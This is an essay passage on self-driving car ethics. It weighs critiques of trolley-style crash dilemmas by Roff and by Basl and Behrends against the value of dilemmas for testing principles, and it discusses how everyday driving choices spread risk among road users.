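Some critics think crash dilemmas are the wrong way to study a car's ethics. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, points out that a self-driving car makes a long sequence of decisions with incomplete information, while the trolley problem involves a single decision with known results. To learn what to do in a crash dilemma, a car might have to practise it hundreds or thousands of times, and someone would first have to specify the right answer. She argues that surveys cannot provide that answer because they only show what people think. She would rather examine the goals and trade-offs that engineers build into the car's reward function.

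In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants half of the training data to consist of unavoidable accidents, while the other wants none, because such accidents are rare and training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving. If the second programmer is right, the best policy might occasionally steer into five people instead of one and still follow the principle of saving the most lives, because it would cause fewer deaths in total.

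This is a good objection to copying verdicts from dilemmas into a car, but it does not make the dilemmas irrelevant. Basl and Behrends accept that dilemmas can help to test general principles, which apply to the design of the whole system. They also note that a car will do something in an unavoidable accident even if nobody trained it for one. If it consistently sacrificed passengers or pedestrians, someone would have to justify or correct that behaviour.

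The claim about who creates the risk also applies outside crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats emergency braking, following distance and the way a car passes cyclists as moral choices about how much risk each road user bears. Rule 5 of the German commission requires cars to drive defensively and to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, so that dilemmas do not arise. In these situations, protecting a pedestrian may delay the passengers by a few seconds or require a hard stop. Asking passengers to accept this is much easier to justify than asking them to give up their lives, but none of the Moral Machine's dilemmas shows how much delay or discomfort people would accept to make pedestrians safer.
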